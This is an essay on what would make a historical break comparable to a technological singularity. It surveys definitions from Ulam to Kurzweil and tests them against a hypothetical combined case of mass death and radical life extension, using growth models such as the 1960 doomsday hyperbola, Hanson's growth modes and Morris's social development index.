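# What would count as a break in history on the scale of a technological singularity

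## What the singularity was said to be, and the case that tests it

A technological singularity is a predicted transition after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Most authors who predict one expect machines or people of superhuman intelligence to cause it, and many expect it by the middle of the twenty-first century. They borrowed the word from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function has no defined value, and from physics, where it is the point at the centre of a black hole where density would in theory become infinite. Much of the writing on the subject is about whether and when the transition will come. But people can also compare other upheavals to a singularity, and it is not obvious what a war, a plague or a medical discovery would have to do to count as equally big.

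### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The idea first appeared in print in an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in 1957, by his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live, which together seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

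This one sentence, paraphrased from memory, is all there is, and its grammar does not show which of the two men said what. Just before it, Ulam reports von Neumann's fear that people might one day lose interest in science and turn their minds to entirely different things, so "human affairs" in the next sentence probably includes culture as well as machines. The sentence describes a trend leading up to the singularity and an effect once it arrives, but not what happens at the point itself, and it mentions neither a superhuman mind nor a mechanism.

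The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The force of the explosion depends on whether each round of design brings as large a gain as the one before. Good's argument supplies the cause missing from Ulam's sentence about the effect, but it contains very little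 about life afterwards.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, first wrote about the singularity in the magazine *Omni* in 1983. He gave the idea its best-known form in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), a paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA. He predicted a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth, caused by technology creating entities with greater than human intelligence. He listed four ways this could happen, not all of which require artificial intelligence: computers could "wake up", large networks could do so together with their users, interfaces could become so close that the user counts as superhuman, or biology could be used to improve the human brain. Whichever came first, he expected greater intelligence to speed up progress, including progress in making still greater intelligence. People would have to discard their old models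 of the world, and could not foresee what would replace them.

Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence but remarked that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress. For Vinge, superhumanity was the essence of the singularity, and without it we would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Later in the paper he described a world in which computer hardware becomes very powerful but then stops improving because nobody manages to automate the design work, and no machine ever wakes up. Vinge thought people would probably regard this period as a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress. So on his definition, a society could become richer and stranger than any in the historical record without going through a singularity.

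The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to its largest audience, and he again defined it by its effects. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) described a future period in which technological change is "so rapid, its impact so deep, that human life will be irreversibly transformed". He promised, among other things, that people would live as long as they want, which he distinguished from living forever. He conceded that there would be no break in the strict mathematical sense, because growth rates would stay finite, and that history would appear to rupture only to humans who had not enhanced themselves. Kurzweil too quoted Ulam's sentence, but he cut the words about changes in the mode of human life, which leaves technology as the only thing that accelerates.

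The emphasis had moved again by 2024. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil defined the singularity as the merging of people with AI, which the 2005 chapter had described as something the singularity would involve. In this merger, layers of virtual neurons in the cloud would extend the human brain and multiply its computing power millions of times. He expected this around 2045.

### What the accounts have in common

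Definitions of the singularity vary so much that they may not describe a single idea. In *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 collection of essays by advocates and critics, Eden, Moor and colleagues found that authors disagreed about a singularity's causes, consequences and timescale, and even about whether it was an event or a period. But two features recurred. One was acceleration, a rising rate of growth in some quantity, such as computing power per dollar or economic output. The other was discontinuity, a turning point in human history. The editors counted a text as being about a technological singularity if and only if it included both.

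In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) concluded that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century combine three features: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. By superintelligence he meant minds so far beyond ours that intelligence tests could no longer measure them. He explains in a footnote that the earlier definition left superintelligence out because it seemed to be implied. Adding it matters because it makes the cause part of the definition. With only the first two features, any runaway growth that ended in a historical turning-point would qualify, whatever drove it.

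Eden's conclusion is good evidence about how people use the word, but weaker evidence about the world. Even if every careful account of a singularity includes superintelligence, something else might change history as much. The three features also do not always appear together. Eden reports that the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts both acceleration and superintelligence but rejects the discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale he sees no reason to think this step more important than earlier increases in complexity.

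Eden also separates two scenarios called the singularity. In one, artificial superintelligence emerges and may threaten human existence. In the other, people overcome disease, ageing and hunger by merging with their technology and becoming posthuman, meaning they are no longer human in some basic capacity. Both scenarios involve superior intelligence and an enormous change, so the term can apply whether the change is good or bad.

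*An overview of models of technological singularity*, a survey by Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, lists nine meanings found in the literature, which suggests even less agreement. The table summarizes them. The right-hand column, which is not part of Sandberg's survey, shows whether each meaning concerns the cause of the change, its effects, or the shape of the growth curve along the way.

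| Meaning | What it refers to | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Growth curve |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the making of better technology | Cause |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a feedback loop | Cause |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology creates minds that are smarter than human ones | Cause |
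| Prediction horizon | People can no longer predict the future from what they know now | Effect |
| Phase transition | New forms of organisation take over, for instance when posthumans succeed humans | Effect |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both rewards and instability until a crisis comes | Cause and effect |
| Inflexion point | Growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down | Growth curve |
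| Infinite progress | The rate of progress reaches infinity in finite time | Growth curve |

Some of these meanings are nearly opposites. Acceleration ends at an inflexion point but continues forever under infinite progress, which Sandberg thinks few people, if any, find plausible. Others don't require a superhuman mind. A complexity disaster, for example, could result from the ordinary growth of cities and markets. Sandberg groups the main uses under accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence, and he notes that many writers, including Vinge, mix them. He adds that a singularity might be local or global, fast or slow, and reports that some critics would rather drop the word.

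### Being a singularity and being as large as one

Much of this confusion comes from treating two questions as one. The first is whether a given change is a singularity. If Vinge and Eden are right about the word, that depends largely on the change's cause, and one answers it by looking for superhuman intelligence. The second is whether the change is as large as a singularity is supposed to be, which depends on its effects on people and their affairs. Seismologists make a similar distinction when they assign a magnitude to an underground nuclear test without classifying it as an earthquake.

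Some definitions separate the break in history from its trigger. The first clause of Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* describes an unprecedented radical discontinuity in human history, and the second gives the trigger, AIs comprehensively more intelligent than humans. Without the second clause, the first still describes something one can look for.

Here, a break is a transition after which human affairs no longer follow their earlier pattern. A break is singularity-scale if its effects are as large as those people expect of a technological singularity, whatever its cause.

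A follower of Vinge could object that the separation is idle. Perhaps only superhuman intelligence can produce effects of this size, in which case to ask about other causes is to ask about nothing. That may be so, but it is a claim about what causes what, and it needs evidence. One cannot even state it without some independent idea of how large the effects are. Vinge had such an idea, since he compared the coming change to the rise of humankind. (He chose an example in which greater intelligence was again the cause, so the comparison does not settle the matter in either direction.)

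A superhuman machine might also exist and change rather little, if people could confine it and use its answers safely. The engineer Eric Drexler thought they could, but Vinge replied that confinement was intrinsically impractical. Their disagreement about whether such a machine must cause great change only makes sense if the machine and the change are separate things.

### The combined case

An example that has the effect without its usual cause helps show what the effect amounts to. In the combined case, a hypothetical example, most of the people in the world die suddenly, while a small minority gains radical life extension, a lengthening of life far beyond present limits. Nobody has built a superhuman machine, and the long-lived think no better than people do today. The deaths and the long lives may have a common origin or may merely coincide.

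The combined case cannot be a singularity in Vinge's sense, because it lacks what he considers the essence of one. Eden's three features give the same result. The answer is much less clear in the words that Ulam reported, where the test is whether human affairs, as we know them, could continue with most people dead and a few who expect to live for centuries. Kurzweil's 2005 definition is harder to apply. The case appears to transform human life irreversibly, including the place of death in it, which is one of the things his chapter expects the singularity to change. But he also requires rapid technological change, and a plague followed by one medical discovery may not amount to that.

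The case is also awkward for the existing literature, which usually treats mass death as an alternative to a singularity or a result of one, and long life as one of its benefits. Eden and colleagues mention a global economic and ecological collapse, the forecast made famous by *The Limits to Growth* in 1972, as something that other futurists expect *instead* of a singularity. They include the conquest of ageing and death in their posthuman scenario. Vinge lists the physical extinction of humanity as a possible result of the arrival of superhuman minds, and adds that it may not be the scariest one.

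Death on this scale affects almost everyone but leaves the survivors the same kind of creature as before, while very long life changes a basic condition of being human for hardly anyone. Two people could therefore accept the same description of the case and still disagree about its scale. One who judges a change by how many people it affects will focus on the deaths, while one who judges it by how deeply it alters the human condition will focus on the long-lived few. Their judgments will also depend on what share of humanity dies, how small the long-lived minority is, whether its members can pass long life on to their children, and whether the remaining population recovers.

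Six criteria recur in the definitions above, in one form or another:

- Speed: how quickly the change runs its course, compared with the time people need to adjust to it.
- Size: how far life after the change differs from life before it.
- Reach: the share of people, regions and activities that the change affects.
- Unpredictability: how far people who live before the change are unable to foresee what comes after it.
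- Change in what humans are: whether those who live afterwards have gained or lost some basic capacity, to the point of being posthuman.
- Permanence: whether the earlier pattern of human affairs is gone for good or could return.

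## How sudden the change must be

People who call a change sudden, or say that a curve "goes vertical", may mean any of several things, and the curve they most often have in mind shows none of them. Speed looks like the easiest of the six criteria to measure, because population, output and length of life are all recorded as dated numbers, but how to measure it depends on which meaning is intended.

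### Jumps, bends and singularities

Let x be some quantity, such as the number of people alive, and let t be the date. A jump is a gap in x itself. Up to some date s the quantity has the value a, and straight afterwards it has the value b:

x = a before s; x = b after s

Every large change takes some time, so a jump is a change that happens too quickly for its gradual course to show at the scale of the graph. A plague that killed half of humanity in a month would look like a jump on a graph covering a century, but like a steep slope on a graph covering that month.

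A change in growth rate leaves no gap. The quantity grows at the rate r until s and at the rate q from then on:

x = a·e^(r(t − s)) before s; x = a·e^(q(t − s)) after s

The two pieces meet at the value a, so people can live through the change without noticing it. If growth rises from 1 to 5 per cent a year, x is only about 4 per cent above its old path after one year, but after fifty years it is seven times as high as that path.

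At a mathematical singularity, x grows beyond every limit as t approaches some date T:

x = C / (T − t)

With C set at 100, x is 10 when T is ten years away, 100 when it is one year away, and 36,500 when it is one day away. At T, the formula divides by zero, so x has no value.

Ordinary exponential growth, x = a·e^(rt), has no gap, keeps the same growth rate forever and stays finite at every date. The point where its graph seems to bend and "take off" depends on how tall one draws the axis. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor, the curve becomes a straight line. A quantity can therefore grow exponentially to an enormous size without any break. Kurzweil describes technological progress as exponential, so his rupture has to come from something other than the curve.

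### Why hyperbolic growth ends on a date

In exponential growth, each year's increase is proportional to the quantity already there. Suppose that the increase is proportional to the square of the quantity instead:

dN/dt = kN²

The growth rate, which is the increase divided by N, is now kN, so it rises as N rises. To solve the equation, consider 1/N. Its rate of change is −(1/N²) × dN/dt, which equals −k. So 1/N falls by the same amount, k, every year. A positive number that falls by a fixed amount each year must reach zero on a definite date, and if T is that date, then

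1/N = k(T − t), and so N = 1 / (k(T − t))

As 1/N approaches zero, N passes every finite limit. This is hyperbolic growth. Each doubling takes half the time remaining before T. With a hundred years to go, the next doubling takes fifty years, the one after that twenty-five, then twelve and a half, so infinitely many doublings fit into the century.

Sandberg reviews a range of growth models and notes that a quantity becomes infinite at a finite date if its rate of increase is proportional to any power of the quantity greater than 1, not only the square. A rising growth rate alone does not guarantee this. If the growth rate rises in proportion to the logarithm of the quantity, the quantity eventually outgrows every exponential but stays finite at all dates. If it rises in proportion to the square of the logarithm, there is a singularity. No historical record is precise enough to tell these two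 cases apart, so evidence that growth has accelerated does not show that it is heading for infinity.

A model by the economist Michael Kremer, which Sandberg summarizes, also offers a plausible reason why human numbers might have grown hyperbolically. In the model, more people produce more inventions, and better technology lets the land support more people at subsistence level. The equation with N² follows from assuming that the growth rate of technology is proportional to population and that population follows technology.

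### Infinity on 13 November 2026

The most famous hyperbola in this field comes from three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that crowding affects humans differently from fruit flies in a milk bottle. Animals that cannot communicate well compete with one another, and their growth slows as their numbers rise. People can form coalitions against nature, so a larger population may be better at keeping its members alive. The three authors therefore let the growth rate rise with some power of N and used 24 estimates of world population, going back to the time of Christ, to find the power. Their result was

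N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that the formula is almost exactly the simple hyperbola derived above. Its typical error was about 7 per cent. It becomes infinite at 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. The choice of day was partly a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, as Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) points out.

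In 1960 there are 66.87 years left. Raising 66.87 to the power 0.99 gives about 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives a calculated population of 2.79 billion. The table shows the same calculation for later years beside the actual population, which is based on United Nations estimates. FindEasy lists the years in which the population passed each billion up to the seventh, DataReportal's *Digital 2026* (2025) gives 15 November 2022 for the eighth, and StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) gives the UN's projection for the middle of 2026.

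| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.52 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.66 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.88 | about 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | just under 8 |
| Mid-2026 | about 480 | 8.30 |

When 13 November came, there were still about 8.3 billion people.

Commentators disagree about when world population stopped following the formula. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, dates the departure to the early 1970s. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) puts it around 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming*, found that population was still above the formula's prediction in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday.

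Most of the disagreement disappears when the growth rate is separated from the number of people. The formula requires a growth rate that rises every year, from 1.5 per cent in 1960 to 3.7 per cent in 2000. The real rate peaked in the early 1960s, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), and was about 1.2 per cent by the early 2000s. But the real population was above the formula's figure in 1960 and at first grew faster, so the formula took three decades to catch up. Korotayev also uses a slightly different curve, 215 billion divided by the years left until 2027, which starts higher, at 3.2 billion in 1960, and the population drops below it sooner.

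Kremer's model helps to locate the cause. The link from people to inventions may well have held, but the link from inventions to more people broke. As people grew richer they had fewer children, and wealth began to grow faster than population. Von Foerster and his colleagues had proposed a social control mechanism they called a "peoplo-stat", and calculated that keeping the population constant would mean cutting the birth rate to about half. According to SciTechDaily, the global birth rate is now slightly less than half of what it was in 1960, though no single mechanism caused the fall. The population is still growing because mortality has fallen too, and the United Nations (2024) expects it to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

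In an essay on the anniversary, reported by Nautilus, the economist Javier Birchenall says he thinks the mathematics was sound and the mistake was to treat the conditions of one period as permanent. Birchenall calculates that someone in 200 BCE who extrapolated from Neolithic trends would have expected today's population by the year 1000. Still, the hyperbola was more accurate than the forecasts of demographers in the 1960s and 1970s, who repeatedly predicted too little growth.

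A formula with a singularity can describe two thousand years of population growth fairly well and still be useless for predicting what happens at the date of the singularity. Physicists treat a singularity in their equations as a sign that the theory has reached the limit of where it applies, and Sandberg recommends treating growth models the same way. Korotayev interprets the doomsday formula as showing that an old pattern of population growth could not last much longer. The pattern did end, so there was a break, but it was a slowdown that began decades before the predicted date. Most people alive at the time would have noticed only that families were getting smaller.

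### One curve or several steps

World output, unlike population, kept growing fast after 1960, which allows a different account of the same history. The economist Robin Hanson divides it into growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly constant interval. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he used 54 estimates of world product over two million years, most of them derived from population figures by assuming that people long lived near subsistence. His preferred model has three modes, with the economy doubling every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry. When he wrote, the economy was actually doubling about every 15 years. He explained the difference by saying that the move to industry was still under way and that the new mode would not outweigh the old one until 2020.

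Hanson's model also has a number for how abrupt each transition is. If x and y are the outputs of the old and new modes, he combines them as

(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

When a is 1, the two growth modes add up. When a is much larger than 1, the total stays close to the larger mode, so growth switches sharply from one rate to the other. When a is below 1, the modes reinforce each other and the transition is gradual. Hanson's best estimates of a were 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry, which freed workers from farms and made the farms more productive.

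The modes fit the estimates with an average error of 1.7 per cent, against 10 per cent for the best hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004. This comparison somewhat favors the modes, because Hanson's model has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has two or three. The evidence for the first mode is also very thin, since only two population estimates cover the entire period before 10,000 BC.

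Each mode was more than a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson calculated that if another followed with a similar acceleration, the economy would double every one to three weeks. That would be a change in growth rate as defined above, without a singularity. But the forecast rests on very few earlier transitions, including the one from the growth of animal brains to the spread of human hunters. Hanson also used the same method to estimate when the next mode should arrive, and his preferred model gave 1976 and 1996, both already past.

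The rival view is that one accelerating process runs through the whole record. David Roodman has defended it with a model in which growth is hyperbolic on average but subject to random shocks. This view requires only one mechanism, while Hanson's requires several. Kremer found some independent support for it in societies long cut off from one another, where those that started with larger populations developed technology faster. Ben Garfinkel's review, *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, questions whether the record shows this smooth acceleration.

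Much of the argument is about data. Standard estimates have the population growing faster between AD 1 and 1500 than in the ten thousand years before, as it must if growth is hyperbolic. But the size of the difference depends heavily on the estimate for AD 1, which could easily be wrong by a factor of one and a half. Some of the early figures are also partly guesses, shaped by their compilers' ideas of how populations grow, so a curve fitted to them may reflect those ideas. In a comment on the review, Roodman accepted that the data may be too poor for elaborate mathematics to add much to verbal argument, but objected that a curve plus an unexplained error term can fit anything, even the Manhattan skyline, and that a serious test has to state how the errors arise.

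Such data can't settle the dispute. The view that growth rose in steps has further support, because industry also brought city life, smaller families and new forms of government within a short period, and a smooth curve doesn't explain why these changes came together. The dispute matters here because it decides whether farming and industry were breaks. On Hanson's account, each replaced one pattern of growth with another, while on Roodman's the same pattern held throughout and an observer with the equation could have predicted both.

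### Measuring a jump in years

A jump in one quantity is hard to compare with a jump in another. Is a tripling of explosive power larger than a 20 per cent rise in the speed of ships? The research group AI Impacts uses a measure that puts both on one scale, by asking how many years of progress at the old rate arrived at once:

size of jump = (new value − value expected from the old trend) ÷ yearly progress on the old trend

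If a record had risen by 2 units a year and suddenly stood 60 units above its expected value, the jump would equal thirty years of progress at the earlier rate. For exponential trends, the same calculation uses logarithms. A sudden tripling equals about 55 years of progress if the earlier growth was 2 per cent a year, but little more than three years if it was 40 per cent.

The measure captures surprise relative to the past, which is part of what people mean by a break. It doesn't measure importance, so a sudden jump in the height of flagpoles equal to a century of earlier growth would score highly even though it would matter little. The result also depends on which earlier years one counts as the trend, and if the quantity was flat before the jump, the formula divides by zero.

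If three quarters of today's 8.3 billion people died, about 2.1 billion would remain. The world population passed 2 billion in 1927, so the deaths would undo nearly a century of growth.

AI Impacts has also examined a test of suddenness for the whole economy, proposed by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. A takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The idea is that a slow takeoff gives people a warning, because growth is already extraordinary but still leaves time to react. AI Impacts generalized the test and checked it against the past, asking whether the economy had always completed a doubling within 4n years before it began one that took n years.

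Under this test, growth along a pure hyperbola counts as slow, even though it reaches infinity on a known date. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so a two-year doubling always comes before a one-year doubling. An economy that jumped straight from doubling every fifteen years to doubling every two weeks would count as fast, even if it never approached infinity.

### Lists of milestones

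Some writers look for acceleration in events instead of quantities. They list the great turning points since the origin of life or of the galaxy, and plot how quickly each follows the last. Kurzweil made such a graph famous, using a list of 27 milestones by the physicist Theodore Modis that runs from the first stars to the internet. Alexander Panov, a physicist in Moscow, independently compiled a list of 20.

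Korotayev turned the gaps between milestones into rates, so that a gap of a thousand years becomes a thousandth of a milestone per year, and fitted a curve to each list. Modis's list gave a rate of about 2.05 divided by the years left until 2029, and Panov's about 1.89 divided by the years left until 2027. Each curve accounted for 99.9 per cent of the variation. Both are hyperbolas, although Kurzweil calls the pattern exponential. On both curves, there is about one milestone per thousand years two thousand years before the end date, and about one per century two hundred years before it.

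Korotayev at first distrusted both lists because he had many objections to their dates and choices, but he changed his mind when he saw how closely they agreed. The two lists shared no sources, and Panov worked largely from Russian literature. The end date also matched von Foerster's.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber found a similar pattern in the paper *2006* (Schmidhuber, 2007) by counting back from about 2040 in human lifetimes of 80 years. Modern humans began to spread from Africa 512 lifetimes before that date. They invented the bow and arrow at 256 lifetimes, agriculture at 128 and writing at 64, and the series continues to halve until it reaches the personal computer at half a lifetime. Schmidhuber allowed each date an error of about 10 per cent.

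Schmidhuber then gave the best reason to doubt his list, which is that people may give equal space to ever longer stretches of the past, including in the history books they write, with one chapter for the last 40 years, one for the 40 years before that, one for the 80 before that, and so on. Important events would then seem to speed up towards the present no matter when the author lived. He added that he was born in 1963 and would like to see the singularity himself, which might have affected what he noticed.

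A habit of memory would be enough to produce almost exactly the formula Korotayev found in both lists. Suppose that a compiler's milestones lie 640, 320, 160 and 80 years before some date near the present. The gap after the first is 320 years, half of its distance from that date, and the later gaps follow the same rule. The rate of milestones is therefore always 2 divided by the distance, which nearly matches Korotayev's formula.

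The close fit is also less impressive because the dates run from billions of years ago to a few decades ago, and over such a range an error of a factor of two in one date hardly shows. The independence of the lists is little help, since it protects against the individual tastes of Modis and Panov, but both men were writing around 2000 and would have shared any tendency to remember more events from the recent past. Sandberg raises the same concern about memory and adds that compilers can unknowingly pick events that suit their expectations.

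Korotayev's strongest reply is that population counts do not depend on which events people find memorable. Citing calculations by Alexey Fomin, he notes that the human population grew by a similar factor, about 2.5 to 2.8, between one of Panov's milestones and the next. If so, the rate of milestones rose in proportion to population, as expected if more people have more ideas. This suggests that the lists are not pure illusion, but it also ties them to a growth curve that population no longer follows.

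Even among those who accept the pattern, most do not expect it to continue. Taken literally, the curve for Panov's list requires nearly four shifts a year on the scale of the Industrial Revolution by the middle of 2026. Korotayev rejects that reading and thinks the deceleration began around the 1970s. Modis had fitted his own data with an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply in the middle and then levels off, and placed the present about halfway up. *The 'crisis of noosphere' as a limiting factor* (Lahoz-Beltra, 2014) reports Modis's general argument that all natural growth follows such curves and only looks exponential early on, so future milestones should become rarer. That is too sweeping as a law, since one S-curve can follow another, as in Hanson's modes. Still, it shows that the same list can support a forecast of either an explosion or a lull.

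### Which clock to use

Whether any of these changes is sudden depends on the unit of time. Hanson's move from hunting to farming is sharp beside a doubling time of 224,000 years, but farming populations had been growing for several thousand years before they outweighed the hunters, and no one alive could have watched it happen. Under farming the economy took about eleven lifetimes to double. At the recent pace of fifteen years, it doubles more than five times in one. (Historians still dispute how quickly the Industrial Revolution itself took hold.)

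The timescale for judging whether a change is sudden depends on what has to adjust to it. For food supplies, hospitals and governments in an emergency, that timescale is a year. Over a generation, about thirty years, children can learn trades different from their parents' and a society can replace most of its officials and many of its laws. A lifetime is a looser limit, within which the same person can remember the world before the change and live in the world after it. If the change takes longer than that, each generation grows up with conditions that seem normal to it, and the transformation may be complete without anyone living through much of it.

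A lifetime seems the longest a change could take and still be comparable to a technological singularity. Human affairs "as we know them" have to end within the lifetime of people who knew them, and Vinge and Kurzweil both describe something that people already alive would experience. A limit of one year would be too strict, because it would exclude a transformation spread over a decade, which would still leave most adults with skills and plans suited to the world before it.

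In the combined case, the deaths are sudden on any of these timescales, but the long lives take decades to appear. The treatment lowers the yearly risk of dying, and even if it arrives overnight, a woman who receives it at 40 will not reach 120 for another eighty years. Her plans and her neighbours' feelings about her may change within a week, but for decades the only visible sign of her long life will be that she has not yet grown old.

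## How large the change must be, and how many people it must reach

How large a change is depends on what we measure and whose lives we measure it in. Vinge specified neither when he compared the singularity to the rise of humankind. Other writers have estimated the size of the great changes of the past, but their estimates differ widely, partly because some describe the most advanced societies, some the average person and some the world as a whole.

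### Sixteen thousand years on one scale

Ian Morris, a historian and archaeologist at Stanford, wanted to explain why Western countries came to dominate the world, and thought the debate had stalled because nobody agreed on what they were trying to explain. Morris (2010), in *Social Development*, defines it as a group's ability to master its physical and intellectual environment and get things done. He scores East and West from 14,000 BC to AD 2000 on four traits:

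- Energy capture: all the energy a person uses in a day, as food, fuel and raw materials.
- Organisation: the population of the largest city, which stands in for a society's ability to organise itself.
- War-making capacity: the numbers, weapons, speed and supplies of its armed forces.
- Information technology: how many people can read, write and calculate, multiplied by a factor for the tools they have.

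On each trait the leading society of 2000 receives 250 points, and all others receive points in proportion. Americans in that year used about 230,000 kilocalories each per day, so 920 kilocalories are worth one point, and the 4,000 that an Ice Age hunter used are worth 4.36. Tokyo, with 26.7 million people, sets the standard for cities. One point therefore takes 106,800 inhabitants, as Morris (2013), in *The Measure of Civilization*, explains, and New York's 16.7 million earn the West 156 points. Adding up the four traits gives these scores for the West:

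| Trait | 1900 | 2000 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy capture | 100 | 250 | 2.5 times |
| Organisation | 62 | 156 | 2.5 times |
| War-making capacity | 5 | 250 | 50 times |
| Information technology | 3 | 250 | 78 times |
| Total | 170 | 906 | 5.3 times |

Some of these numbers are much more certain than others. Morris calls the fiftyfold rise in war-making capacity a guesstimate and thinks a hundredfold rise is probably just as plausible. He also scores only the most developed region at each date, because averaging industrial England with Russia's serfs would be hard and would not help explain Western power. Japan alone represents the East in 1900, so China's hundreds of millions of people do not affect the East's score.

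### From 900 points to 5,000

Morris then extended twentieth-century trends into the future. In his projection, the East catches up with the West in 2103, when both have about 5,000 points. That is a gain of some 4,000 points in a century, more than four times the gain since the Ice Age, and Morris concluded that the twenty-first century would be "the greatest discontinuity in the history of the world".

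He calls this projection linear, but a straight line would add another 736 points and reach only about 1,640 by 2100. To reach 5,000, the score has to keep multiplying by 5.3 every century, which is exponential growth at a constant rate of about 1.7 per cent a year. Anything growing at that rate gains more than four times its starting value every hundred years, as the Western score already did when it rose from 170 to 906. If a gain of four times everything before it is the mark of a singularity-scale change, then people born in 1900 have already lived through one.

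The figure of 5,000 also depends heavily on the method of projection. War-making and information technology supplied two thirds of the points gained in the twentieth century. If each trait continued to grow at its own rate, the total in 2100 would be about 33,000, almost all of it from those two. Neither calculation is obviously better, so the projection is best taken to mean only that the total would be very much higher.

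Morris doesn't take the number literally. At 5,000 points the largest city would have 140 million people, and he found it hard to imagine how it could function. In a podcast interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that multiplying today's quantities misses the point. He asked listeners to imagine telling an Ice Age hunter that world output would one day be thirty times as large. The hunter could understand the number, but no society of hunters could produce that much. People would first have to settle in villages, plough fields and accept chiefs, then kings, and everything the hunter held dear would disappear. On this view, a large enough change in quantity matters because the existing way of life cannot accommodate it.

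In *How Big Should Historians Think?*, the historian Kenneth Pomeranz (2011) doubts that Morris's index measures development at all and argues that it measures power. An empire may defeat its neighbours without feeding its own people any better, and a society can greatly affect its surroundings without controlling them. Pomeranz also objects to how Morris combines the traits. Because Morris scales everything to the year 2000, early armies and early writing score almost nothing, and energy makes up 75 to 90 per cent of most pre-industrial scores. The West's 6 per cent lead over the East in energy in 1800 is worth more than four times as many points as all its gains in war-making between 3000 BC and Napoleon. He does not see why the largest city should count for more than the share of people living in towns, which rose between the first century and 1800 while the largest cities barely grew.

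Morris had tested his scores for error. Raising all the Western scores by 10 per cent and lowering the Eastern ones by as much, or the reverse, leaves the broad pattern intact. A shift of 20 per cent gives absurd results, such as ancient Rome scoring above Japan in 1900. This is a fair answer to doubts about the accuracy of his scores, but Pomeranz objects to what they measure. If the index measures power, a very high score is compatible with most people being no better off, or even dead.

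### The Industrial Revolution beside everything else

Another way to judge the size of a change is by its effect on human well-being. In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, Luke Muehlhauser looked for measures with usable estimates going back to 1000 BC and settled on life expectancy, income per head, extreme poverty, energy capture, war-making capacity (as a sign of general technological power) and the share of people living in democracies. The table gives the four whose before and after figures are easiest to compare, with energy and war-making taken from Morris.

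| Measure | Highest level before industry | 2000 | Whom it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | about 30 years | about 66 years | World average |
| Income per head, in 1990 dollars | about 200 | 6,539 | World average |
| Energy per person per day | about 32,000 kilocalories | 230,000 kilocalories | Western core |
| War-making capacity | 0.35 points | 250 points | Western core |

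All six lines bend sharply soon after 1800, and earlier changes are tiny by comparison. Average life expectancy may have varied by about five years before industrialization, and then rose by 36 years. Muehlhauser found no other transition in recorded history, whether for better or worse, that came close.

That includes the great catastrophes. By his estimates, the Black Death killed 9.7 per cent of the world's people, Genghis Khan's conquests 9.5 per cent and the Second World War 2.9 per cent, yet none of them had a lasting effect even on the size of the world population. He would start to worry seriously about a reversal of the industrial gains if 15 per cent of humanity died within three decades, which is roughly four times the combined toll of the First World War and the 1918 influenza. He admits that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and says he chose it because nothing so deadly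 has happened since industrialization began. If three quarters of humanity died, as the combined case might require, the loss would be five times his threshold and far larger than any covered by the evidence.

The comparison has gaps, most of which Muehlhauser points out himself. He found no long-run data on happiness or people's relationships, and had to give up an attempt to trace slavery. He considers the coming of agriculture the best rival to industry, but leaves it out because so little is known about well-being at the time.

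A large change in level is not necessarily a departure from the trend. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) mentions a plot of the size of the world economy against its doubling time. On that plot, which its makers call very crude, the Industrial Revolution falls almost exactly on the trend set by earlier growth. That would fit Roodman's view of a single accelerating process.

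It was also less dramatic for those who lived through it. LSE's *Human Welfare during English industrialization* (2022) reports that between 1800 and 1850 rising wages made individuals in England better off by about 0.7 per cent a year, while their health stagnated. That adds up to about 40 per cent over the fifty years, in the country that industrialized first. The much larger gains in the table took two centuries, so most of them fall outside a single lifetime, which seemed the longest a singularity-scale change could take.

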